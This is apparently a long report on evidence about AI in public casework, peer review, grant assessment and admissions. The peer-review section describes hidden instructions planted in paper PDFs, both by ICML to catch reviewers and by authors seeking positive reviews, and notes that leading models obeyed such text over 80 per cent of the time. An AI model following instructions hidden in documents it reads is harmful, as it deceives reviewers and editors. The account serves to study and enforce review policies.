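| Share of right answers | Plain request, complete facts | Plain request, facts missing | Detailed instructions, complete facts | Detailed instructions, facts missing |
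|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the plain request, the systems detected missing facts only 15 per cent of the time on average. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The wording probably contributed, since the request was for a determination and did not mention the option of withholding one. But a busy official might well word a request the same way.

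With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 became good at spotting gaps but did much worse on cases it could have decided. In a benefits office, an unnecessary "inconclusive" means another round of questions while the claimant waits for money.

Afane and colleagues then made the search for gaps a separate task. If $R$ is the set of legal requirements that apply to a claim and $F$ the set of stated facts, the gaps are

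$$G = \{\, r \in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by } F \,\}$$

and the system may decide only if $G$ is empty. One step lists the requirements from the guidance, another checks each requirement against the facts, and a third reviews those checks and can overturn them. If a critical gap remains, the system names the missing facts instead of deciding. Running on Sonnet 4.5, this method was right on 89 per cent of the complete cases and 89 per cent of the incomplete ones. Without the independent review, the figure for incomplete cases fell to 70 per cent.

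The underlying model was the same, so the improvement came from the procedure. However, Afane and colleagues wrote both the test and the method using the same guidance. They also made cases incomplete by deleting whole facts, whereas real claims contain vague statements and disputes over which facts matter. Newer models have replaced the four they tested, so the 15 per cent does not measure the current failure rate. An agency can still use the test by removing a necessary fact from some of its closed cases and counting how often its own system detects the omission.

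Nobody has yet tested whether such a list of gaps improves an adjudicator's decisions. The list would at least give the adjudicator something specific to check, and it could supply topics for an assistant like Colorado's.

### How a summary shapes a decision

A summary influences a decision through the facts it selects and omits, and it can also drop the uncertainty a person expressed. Suppose an asylum applicant says, "It was around March, I think, but we were moving a lot," and the summary reads "arrested in March". If a document in the file gives the date as May, the applicant's honest uncertainty looks like a contradiction, and the official may doubt the rest of the account.

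Two measures separate the ways in which a summary can go wrong:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements the file supports}}{\text{all statements in the summary}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{decisive facts in the summary}}{\text{decisive facts in the file}}$$

If a file contains ten facts that could change the decision and the summary accurately reports eight of them, precision is 100 per cent and recall is 80 per cent. A reader who checks every sentence of the summary against the file will find no errors, but must read the whole file to find the two missing facts.

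### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots of this tool in 2024. Decision-makers with summaries logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reported that reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32 per cent) less, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

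A similar proportion of sampled decisions passed the department's quality check in both groups. The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect decision quality, but the pilot was too small to support that. According to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, the National Audit Office reported that 42 per cent of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 42 to 52 per cent, reviewers would need almost 400 decisions in each group.

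The pilot also didn't test the summaries most likely to mislead decision-makers, because technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had missing information. None of the 11 people interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people can't easily tell what they would have decided after reading something else.

Of the 26 users who answered the survey after the first pilot, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 65 per cent wanted to keep using it. Only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. Some complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from, which reduced the time they saved. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple.

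The summary tool went into full use in April 2026. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reports from documents released under freedom of information law that Home Office specialists have since checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The documents apparently do not explain the other 19. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on that alone cannot make it fail, so the test in effect gives more weight to accuracy than to completeness. The failure rate of 22 per cent is not comparable with the pilot's 9 per cent, because the criteria differ and it is unclear how the Home Office chose the 203 summaries.

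Ministers cite the 23-minute saving and also say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth points out that the time is saved on reading the transcript, and argues that the summary has replaced the record to the extent that there is a saving. That may be too strong, because people can read a long transcript faster once they know what it is about, particularly if they have seen the case before. The Home Office could settle much of this by logging which pages decision-makers open and for how long.

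A March 2026 legal opinion published by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group concluded that the department's asylum tools are probably unlawful. According to the immigration law service EIN, the opinion stresses that the tools create new text instead of just organising existing sources. Johari (2026) adds that the summary does not show where it departs from the applicant's own account. A minister answered in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it only aids their work, but a summary used only as an aid can still depart from the applicant's account without showing it.

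The applicant is the person most likely to notice if a summary omits an important fact. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not tell them about the summary or let them see it. Showing it to them would be a simple way to check for omissions, although it would take time and some applicants would need a translation.

The Home Office also piloted a search assistant that finds and summarises policy information about applicants' home countries. Its users reported saving 37 minutes a case, again with no visible change in decision quality. The assistant gives references, and decision-makers have to open the full policy document before relying on a summary. Officials can check these summaries more easily than interview summaries that lack page numbers. Even so, only 54 per cent of surveyed users said they would continue using the assistant.

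### Barring referrals and a near miss

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer people who may pose a risk, and triage caseworkers review each referral first. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that attaches an AI summary to every referral arriving through its online portal. Each point in the summary cites the document it came from, and caseworkers must still review the evidence and make every decision. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

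The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and finally on roughly 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. About 16 caseworkers use the tool for around 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each, which is three or four per working day. That should leave them time to read most files if triage is their main work.

Illingworth points out that the tool's automated checks can miss errors made before the summary is written. The software searches the referral for relevant passages, a language model summarizes them, and the checks test whether the summary follows from those passages. If the search misses a page, or another model describes a photograph badly, the summary can still pass every check, and all its citations will lead to the right place. A caseworker might then close a referral that should have gone further.

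The DBS relies on people to manage this risk, and its record lists training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth concludes that AI should not do this work, which goes further than the evidence. No one has published how often the summaries omit something decisive, or how often caseworkers missed such things before. The DBS could find out by taking closed referrals in which one page decided the outcome and counting how often the summary includes the decisive information from that page. It could then give the same files to caseworkers, some with the summary and some without.

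The government requires central bodies to publish such a record for any tool that "significantly influences" decisions about people, according to a UK government press release. The Home Office has not yet published one for either asylum tool. The DBS record gives few results, but outsiders could identify the omission problem only because the record describes how the tool works.

People may notice an omission or error in an AI summary only by luck. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, focusing on children with special educational needs. One interviewee described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". The social worker noticed, but the interviewee thought the person concerned might otherwise have received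 the wrong care plan.

The story is second-hand, and one near miss is not enough to estimate an error rate. But it illustrates how the check depended on somebody reading the text carefully enough to see that it was wrong. A colleague who knew the case only from the summary would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

### Documents and data at the Central Bank of Ireland

Officials mostly use language models for routine work, such as looking things up in long reports, analysing figures and writing to one another. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tested two such tasks with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates insurers. Participants chose either a document task or a data task and first completed a similar exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them an application running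 GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality, out of 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 | +17% |
| Documents: minutes | 50 | 33 | −34% |
| Data: quality, out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 | −12% |
| Data: minutes | 32.5 | 33.5 | No significant change |

In the document task, participants answered questions about an insurer's report on its finances and management, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used AI. The AI group scored higher partly because GPT-4o tended to give fuller answers, which earned more marks whether or not the user understood the report any better. Two of the questions could be read as asking only for a yes or no. Among people without AI, 35 per cent answered one of them that way and 25 per cent the other, for a mark of 0 or 1. Fewer than 5 per cent of the AI group did so.

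The AI helped most when the answer was in one section of the report and did worse when a good answer needed information from throughout it. This matters for casework because the facts that decide a case are often scattered across the file.

People who scored in the bottom half on the first exercise seemed to gain the most, with scores rising from 1.38 to 2.12 with AI. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next. Scores in the top half fell, but by less with AI (2.67 to 2.28) than without it (2.72 to 2.05). Together with the results from the two adjudicators in Colorado, this modestly supports the idea that weaker performers benefit more.

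On the data task, participants answered questions about a large insurance dataset. Those without AI had a spreadsheet with ready-made pivot tables, which total and cross-tabulate figures, and many were data specialists who had chosen the task. They scored 91 per cent on average, so the AI could have lowered scores much more than it could have raised them. The result is a reason for caution about replacing a good tool that skilled staff already use, but it is weak evidence about less skilled staff or about current models, which are much better at data analysis than GPT-4o.

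Fitzpatrick and colleagues also acknowledge that participants timed themselves, about a quarter dropped out, and the application sometimes failed for up to three hours. In a survey afterwards, 66 per cent of respondents who had used the AI called it effective or very effective. The survey covered both tasks, so a manager who saw only that figure would not have known that the AI had helped with one and made the other worse.

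### Copilot and the missing minutes

The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, produced similarly conflicting results on a larger scale. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that civil servants estimated Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no firm evidence that the tool had raised productivity.

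If the estimate of 26 minutes were right, every hundred staff would gain the working time of almost six more colleagues. Managers should be able to see a gain that large, perhaps in a shorter backlog or more finished work. But people asked how much time a tool saved have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and they may forget the time they spent checking and correcting. In Colorado, half of the adjudicators thought their assistant saved time, but the software recorded a difference of four seconds.

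The time saving could also be real but not show up in output. Five minutes saved on an email may go into a better-written report, a longer conversation with a colleague or leaving work earlier. Some of these are worthwhile, but they would disappoint a department that bought the licences to clear a backlog. The lack of firm evidence in one department also does not prove that Copilot had no effect there.

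Many public bodies don't collect the information needed to tell whether AI improves their work. Lyu and colleagues found that discussions of AI in British councils rarely covered error rates, rework, backlogs or what would have happened without the tool. Interviewees reported time saved and better work-life balance, but one said return on investment was "really hard to prove".

A fair test can be simple. Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered a trial in which each Australian public servant would complete four typical policy tasks, two with AI and two without, and independent senior officials would mark the results. The trial could detect only a large difference because it planned for just 10 to 20 participants. A department with thousands of Copilot licences could run the same design with several hundred people.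 It could also hand out the licences in random order and compare how much work each group finishes and how much of it comes back for correction.

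## AI in peer review and research assessment

Journal editors can't measure the quality of reviews as well as a department can measure its work by counting how much comes back for correction, because no later event proves that a paper deserved acceptance. Funding panels have much the same problem when they decide on grant proposals that several academics have judged.

Most of the evidence on AI in peer review comes from machine learning conferences, which review full papers and have a similar standing to journals in their field. Their organisers have long experimented on their own review process. Their reviewers know AI unusually well, so results may differ in other disciplines.

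### Measuring a review without a right answer

Evaluators have to use substitutes for the missing right answer.

| Measure | What an evaluator can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compare two reviewers or panels on the same paper | Reviewers can share a mistake, and good reviewers may notice different things |
| Errors found | Plant errors in papers and count how many a review catches | Whether the work is new or important |
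| Later corrections | Count corrections and retractions of accepted papers | Good papers that the journal rejected, and errors nobody looked for |
| Usefulness | Ask authors or editors to rate the comments | Whether the comments are right |

Human reviewers have done poorly at reaching consistent decisions and catching errors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees independently judged the same papers and reached different decisions on about 25 per cent of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at another machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had planted. It also cites an experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with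 useless text. Language models tend to write at length, so usefulness ratings may overstate the quality of their reviews.

### More papers than reviewers can handle

Submissions to the ICML conference rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The AAAI conference received about 15,000 papers for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them. Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, almost always unpaid, and Verma (2026) says in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that they face a real temptation to automate it. The surge has coincided with language models that write well in an academic style, so AI may be adding to the load that organisers hope it will relieve.

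### AI feedback on human reviews

Conferences can leave reviewing to people and use AI only to comment on their reviews. Thakkar and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at the ICLR 2025 conference. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the AI could post private suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not propose new criticisms, and it had no access to the reviewer's scores.

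Five instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 language model, produced the suggestions. Two drafted suggestions separately, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed errors and trivial points, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then checked that the suggestions were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If the suggestions failed twice, the software posted nothing. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

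Of the 22,467 reviews randomly selected for feedback, 18,946 received it, and most of the others needed none. Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent of those in the control group. They adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, about one in six of those they received.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. However, the sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions. Among all reviewers selected for feedback, reviews grew by an average of only 14 words more than in the control group.

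The feedback did not significantly change average scores. The acceptance rate was 32.3 per cent for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 per cent for papers with none, a difference that chance could explain. The trial is therefore good evidence that feedback makes some reviews clearer, but not that it improves decisions. A large change in decisions would have been surprising, because the software only helped reviewers express criticisms they had already made.

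ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar pilot for conferences on language processing. It warns that a review the tool doesn't flag is not necessarily a good one.

### An AI review beside the human ones

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review, labelled as such, in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and AAAI told reviewers that only people would decide which papers went forward.

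The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked it against the paper and revised it. All the reviews were ready within a day. Each cost less than a dollar, and OpenAI donated the credits to pay for them.

Authors and committee members completed 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated them worse than the human reviews for overemphasising minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).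 Respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from the AI, so the ratings partly reflect their attitudes to AI.

In the survey, 13.8 per cent of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent said it had not. The AI reviews may have contained little that mattered to the decision, or committee members may have ignored good points or been influenced more than they realised. The pilot's data can't show which explanation is right because every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. AAAI could have measured the effect on decisions by withholding the AI review from a random tenth of papers.

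Biswas and colleagues also used a language model to plant 783 errors in published papers. The full system caught 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for a language model given a single instruction to review the paper. The full system did worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 45 per cent. This fits the most common complaint in the written comments, that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. The test shows that the extra stages helped, but no human reviewers took it, so it can't show whether the system finds more errors than people do.

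The strongest evidence that AI can write better reviews than people comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same drafts. The drafts and human reviews came from a Harvard-run service that pays academics well for careful comments. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which were written by AI. The AI reviews did better on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

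That is an impressive result against unusually good human reviews, but it concerns comments rather than decisions. The service asks reviewers to help authors revise, and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard. King and Worthington did not measure whether the comments improved the papers. They also compared AI alone with people alone, so their results don't show whether an academic who reads the AI's review would judge a paper better than either alone.

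### Reviewers who use AI on their own

Many reviewers already use AI unofficially. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate that reviewers used AI help for at least 15.8 per cent of ICLR reviews in 2024. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection program classed 21 per cent of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. The first figure includes reviews that a person wrote with some AI help, so the two figures measure different things.

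Using AI may make reviewers more lenient. In the 2024 data, papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. But the researchers had to infer from the text of the reviews which reviewers had used AI, and reviewers who turn to AI may be more lenient anyway.

ICML 2026 provided a randomised test of conference rules on language models in peer review. Its conservative policy barred reviewers from using them at all. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Submitters insisted on the ban for 29 per cent of main-track papers. The organisers randomly assigned 1,686 of the other 16,877 papers to the ban.

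| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 59% | 37% |

The senior academics who oversaw the reviews gave slightly higher ratings to those written under the permissive policy, but adjusting for length halved the difference. Rated quality did not differ in a second comparison, which randomly assigned reviewers instead of papers.

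The trial measured the effect of the rules, but many reviewers broke them. Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 eligible people responded to a survey afterwards. Among the reviewers who responded, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The detector's figures imply more breaches, but detectors often misclassify polished human writing as AI text.

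Since the ban reduced AI use only partly, the trial can't rule out the modest leniency found at ICLR. A simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of allowing limited use runs from a 2.7 percentage point decrease in the acceptance rate to a 1.7 point increase. Even with equal acceptance rates, different papers may have been accepted under the two policies. In the Dane County bail trial, the totals stayed level, but different people had to post cash bail.

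NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that should show more about how reviewers actually use AI. For each paper, the experiment randomly determines whether the reviewer works unaided, can chat freely with a built-in language model or gets more structured guidance in using it. The software logs every exchange, so the organisers don't have to guess who used AI.

### Rules and how conferences enforce them

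Conferences have different rules on reviewers' use of language models. ICLR allows it if reviewers disclose the use and take responsibility for the output, while NeurIPS banned it for the core reviewing tasks in 2025.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML enforced its ban. Each paper's PDF contained hidden text instructing any language model to include two phrases in its review. Software had picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. A person checked any review that contained both. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

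The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own work considered. The 795 reviews were about 1.5 per cent of the reviews covered by the ban, far below the share of reviewers who later admitted to using AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap mostly catches careless reviewers who give the PDF to a language model and paste its output into the review form.

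Limited-use rules are even harder to enforce. A reviewer might ask a language model to explain a proof, which the permissive policy allows. The answer might point out a gap in the proof even though the reviewer didn't ask for criticism.

Many people fear that reviewers who use AI will stop reading the papers. ICML caught 51 reviewers using AI in more than half of their reviews despite a ban, and they probably didn't all read every paper closely. But nobody has measured how much reviewers read, with or without AI. A journal could get some evidence by asking reviewers a few factual questions about each paper.

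### Similar reviews and papers written to please the AI

Editors ask several people to review a paper partly because each may notice something different. Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers provide this variety by converting each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. For a paper with $m$ reviews, they averaged the similarity of every pair:

$$\text{similarity within a paper} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

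On 60 ICLR papers, the average was 0.81 for human reviews and 0.88 for AI reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also unusually alike. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in one model's reviews of 22 per cent of papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1 per cent. Among real ICLR 2026 reviews, the difference between AI-generated reviews and the rest was much smaller (0.49 against 0.47).

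Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If the agreement among the AI reviewers came entirely from shared errors, $m$ reviews with a correlation of $\rho$ would reduce noise only as much as this number of independent reviews:

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Four AI reviews would then be worth about 1.6 independent ones. But part of the correlation may come from the AI reviewers correctly recognising the same good papers, and the data can't show how much.

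Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the decision-makers could see the human scores and most papers had more human reviews than AI ones to average.

The case about manipulation is stronger. Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers telling language models to write a positive review, using the same weakness that ICML exploited to catch reviewers. In ICML's tests, most leading models followed hidden instructions more than 80 per cent of the time. Conferences reject papers when they find such text, but most let authors use AI to improve their writing, which can also raise scores. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers using their AI reviews, with no new research, and AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher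 on average. Authors have less to gain from such rewrites when the AI review gives no score, as at AAAI.

### Grant applications

Funders face similar pressure. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grant applications by 2031. Salmon (2026) notes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that people partly blame AI for the number of applications, but that tighter budgets have also increased competition for some grants.

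In September 2026 UKRI announced a retrospective trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions that people made. This puts no applicant at risk, but a high rate of agreement could mean that the AI has learned the panels' prejudices as well as their good judgment. The selective labels problem also applies, because UKRI can't observe what rejected projects would have achieved. Having a second human panel judge some of the same applications would help. If the two panels disagree on a quarter of them, an AI that also disagrees with the first panel on a quarter matches its decisions about as well as another panel would.

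CRANE, a UKRI-funded network, used AI to reject half of the proposals in a call for cybersecurity research before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE agreed to reassess every application after a backlash. If the new assessors do not know which proposals the AI rejected, CRANE could find out how many of those were good.

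The European Research Council (ERC) takes the opposite approach. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to upload any part of a proposal to an outside AI tool, because that would disclose an applicant's unpublished ideas to a third party. Reviewers also may not summarise a proposal with a model on their own computer, because the ERC regards understanding the whole proposal as a core part of the job. They may use AI to polish their language or look up background on the topic. ICML's experience suggests that some reviewers will ignore such rules, so a funder that relies on these rules should at least survey its reviewers anonymously.

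### National research assessment

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels score the quality of universities' research from one to four stars, and the government uses the results to distribute block grants. Panel members discuss their scores and calibrate them across subjects, as *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) describes.

*Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (2022) tested how well an earlier kind of AI could match the panels' provisional scores for 84,966 articles from REF2021. The software used citation figures and other data about each article to choose one of three quality levels. In its best subject, it matched the panel 72 per cent of the time. Using only its highest-confidence predictions raised accuracy but left many more articles for the panels to score.

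Language models can assess the text itself. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) examined the statements that departments submitted to the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) about their facilities, staff and support for research. ChatGPT's scores correlated moderately to strongly with expert scores in 32 of 34 subject areas. Some of this correlation could come from ChatGPT recognising prestigious universities. The REF also published its results in 2022, so they may have been in the training data.

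Even a good correlation would not justify using a model to distribute money, because a model can rank departments correctly and still score all of them too high. In *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT scored case studies of research's effects outside universities too high until the researchers gave it stricter instructions. They also had to compare its scores with departmental averages, because the REF had destroyed the scores of individual case studies. A future assessment could make such research much more informative by keeping individual scores in a secure archive.

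Universities can use AI scores between assessments to estimate how their own papers would do. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) reports percentage scores that ChatGPT 4.1 gave to papers and derives the boundaries between star levels from REF2021 results. Four stars began at 69.06 per cent. Boundaries fitted to past results can reproduce a university's overall profile even if the AI gave the top scores to the wrong papers, so a university should check the scores paper by paper before using them to choose its submissions.

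*Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* recommends using AI scores to check experts' scores for inconsistency or bias, not to replace the experts. A panel could do this by scoring every submission first, then rereading those on which its scores differ most from the AI's. It should also reread some on which the scores agree, without its members knowing which are which. If the panel changes its mind no more often where the scores differed than where they agreed, the AI is not helping it find mistakes.

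## AI in admissions, marking and student support

Virginia Tech also reviews an applicant's essay again when a person and an AI disagree about it. Other universities use AI to suggest marks, to flag students who may drop out and to detect essays that a language model wrote. Of these four uses, only student support has been tested in large trials that follow students for years. Most of the evidence on admissions and marking is about how closely an AI's judgements match a person's, and a close match does not mean the decisions are good.

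### Admissions

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays, which readers score on a 12-point scale. Previously, two people read each essay, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. An AI has now replaced one of the two readers, and a second person reads the essay if the AI's score and the first person's differ by more than two points. People still make every admissions decision. If the university received as many applications as it did for autumn 2025, the change would save about 230,000 human readings, minus the extra readings needed when scores differ too much.

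The lower threshold should catch more slips by individual readers, but it can't catch mistakes that the reader and the AI share. They probably share some. Fortune (2025) reports that the university trained the AI on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. COWC's *College Admissions News* reports that the developers compared several designs and chose a majority vote, citing its lower disagreement with the human reader.

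Suppose that each score is the sum of the essay's real quality $q$, a habit $b$ that the AI has learned from past readers, and a separate error $e$:

$$s_{\text{human}} = q + b + e_{\text{human}} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{AI}} = q + b + e_{\text{AI}}$$

The difference between the scores is $e_{\text{human}} - e_{\text{AI}}$, so any habit they share cancels out. If readers have always marked down plain writing, both scores will be too low by the same amount and no second person will read the essay. Two human readers from the same office could also share a habit, but habits varied from person to person, whereas the same AI now reads every essay.

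Virginia Tech says that its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its FAQs give no figures. Even if the model's scores closely matched those of human readers, that would not show that the university admits the right students. Depending on the university's aims, these might be the students who will graduate or those who will gain most from attending. The university cannot observe either outcome for the applicants it rejects, which is known as the selective labels problem.

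Lira and colleagues (2023) tested AI essay scores against graduation, an outcome that the essays' readers had no part in. They had people code 3,131 application essays for seven personal qualities, such as leadership and perseverance, then trained language models on those codes and scored the essays of 309,594 applicants. The scores slightly improved predictions of who would graduate within six years, beyond what other information predicted. This is better evidence than agreement with readers, but it doesn't show that admissions officers choose better when they see the scores. The applicants also wrote their essays years before ChatGPT, so such scores may be less informative for essays written now.

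The University of Texas at Austin's computer science department trained software called GRADE on admissions decisions. According to Texas Standard, the department used GRADE from 2013 until early 2020 to help evaluate PhD applicants and save the committee time. Inside Higher Ed reports that few people had heard of GRADE before the department announced its end. It did so in a tweet months after it stopped using the software, and after the physicist Yasmeen Musthafa had publicly criticised GRADE. The tweet, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said the department was aware of the "potential to encode bias" in such systems. The university also told reporters that the software had become hard to maintain.

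The department's statement mentioned a possible bias but gave no measurement of it, so GRADE's record doesn't show how much harm it did. The design was still poorly suited to finding good students of the kind the committee used to overlook. If past committees had undervalued applicants from little-known colleges, GRADE would have learned to give such applicants low scores, and a committee that spent less time on low-scoring files would have had less chance to notice the mistake.

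A university that uses an AI reader could have a second person read a random sample of the essays on which the AI and the first reader agree, to estimate how many mistakes go unnoticed. To find out whether the scores pick the right students, it would have to admit some applicants with low scores and see how they perform.

### Marking with a suggested mark in view

In most trials of AI marking, the AI works alone and researchers compare its marks with a person's. Few have tested what happens when a university marker sees the AI's mark first. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. GPT-5.1 marked each handwritten answer five times against a detailed key, and the software proposed the highest of the five marks. A person then saw the answer, all five marks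 and the model's reasoning, and accepted or overruled the proposed mark.

Six experienced markers tried this on sets of 30 answers and also marked by hand, in a balanced order. The time saved was about 23 per cent according to the paper's abstract and about 16 per cent according to its introduction. Either saving would be useful for short weekly tests, which together added at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

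Markers agreed with the AI as closely as two people marking by hand agreed with each other, and sometimes more closely. Because markers who simply deferred to the AI would also agree with it closely, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had teaching assistants mark a random subset without seeing the AI's marks, which is the right way to check for this.

Proposing the highest of the AI's five marks protects students from a stray low one, but it also inflates marks. If the five marks vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point out of ten, the highest will on average be about 0.6 points above their mean. The researchers also couldn't find a level of disagreement among the five marks that reliably separated harmless variation from real errors, so a marker can't safely check only the answers on which the AI was inconsistent.

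A larger randomised experiment shows how much a wrong suggested mark can influence markers, though its participants were school teachers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with five answers and a list of which answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

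When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from an AI. The gap was 14 per cent larger with the AI, though the headline figure, which comes from a regression, is 22 per cent. When the suggested mark was too generous, its source made no significant difference. Teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, which is another reason not to use trust as a measure of reliance.

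The similarity between the two groups is more troubling than the difference. The harsh suggested mark of 5 was 3 points below the fair mark, and teachers removed only about half of that error on average, even with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them. Every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes an experiment with school teachers that includes a group with no AI input.

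### How good the suggested marks are

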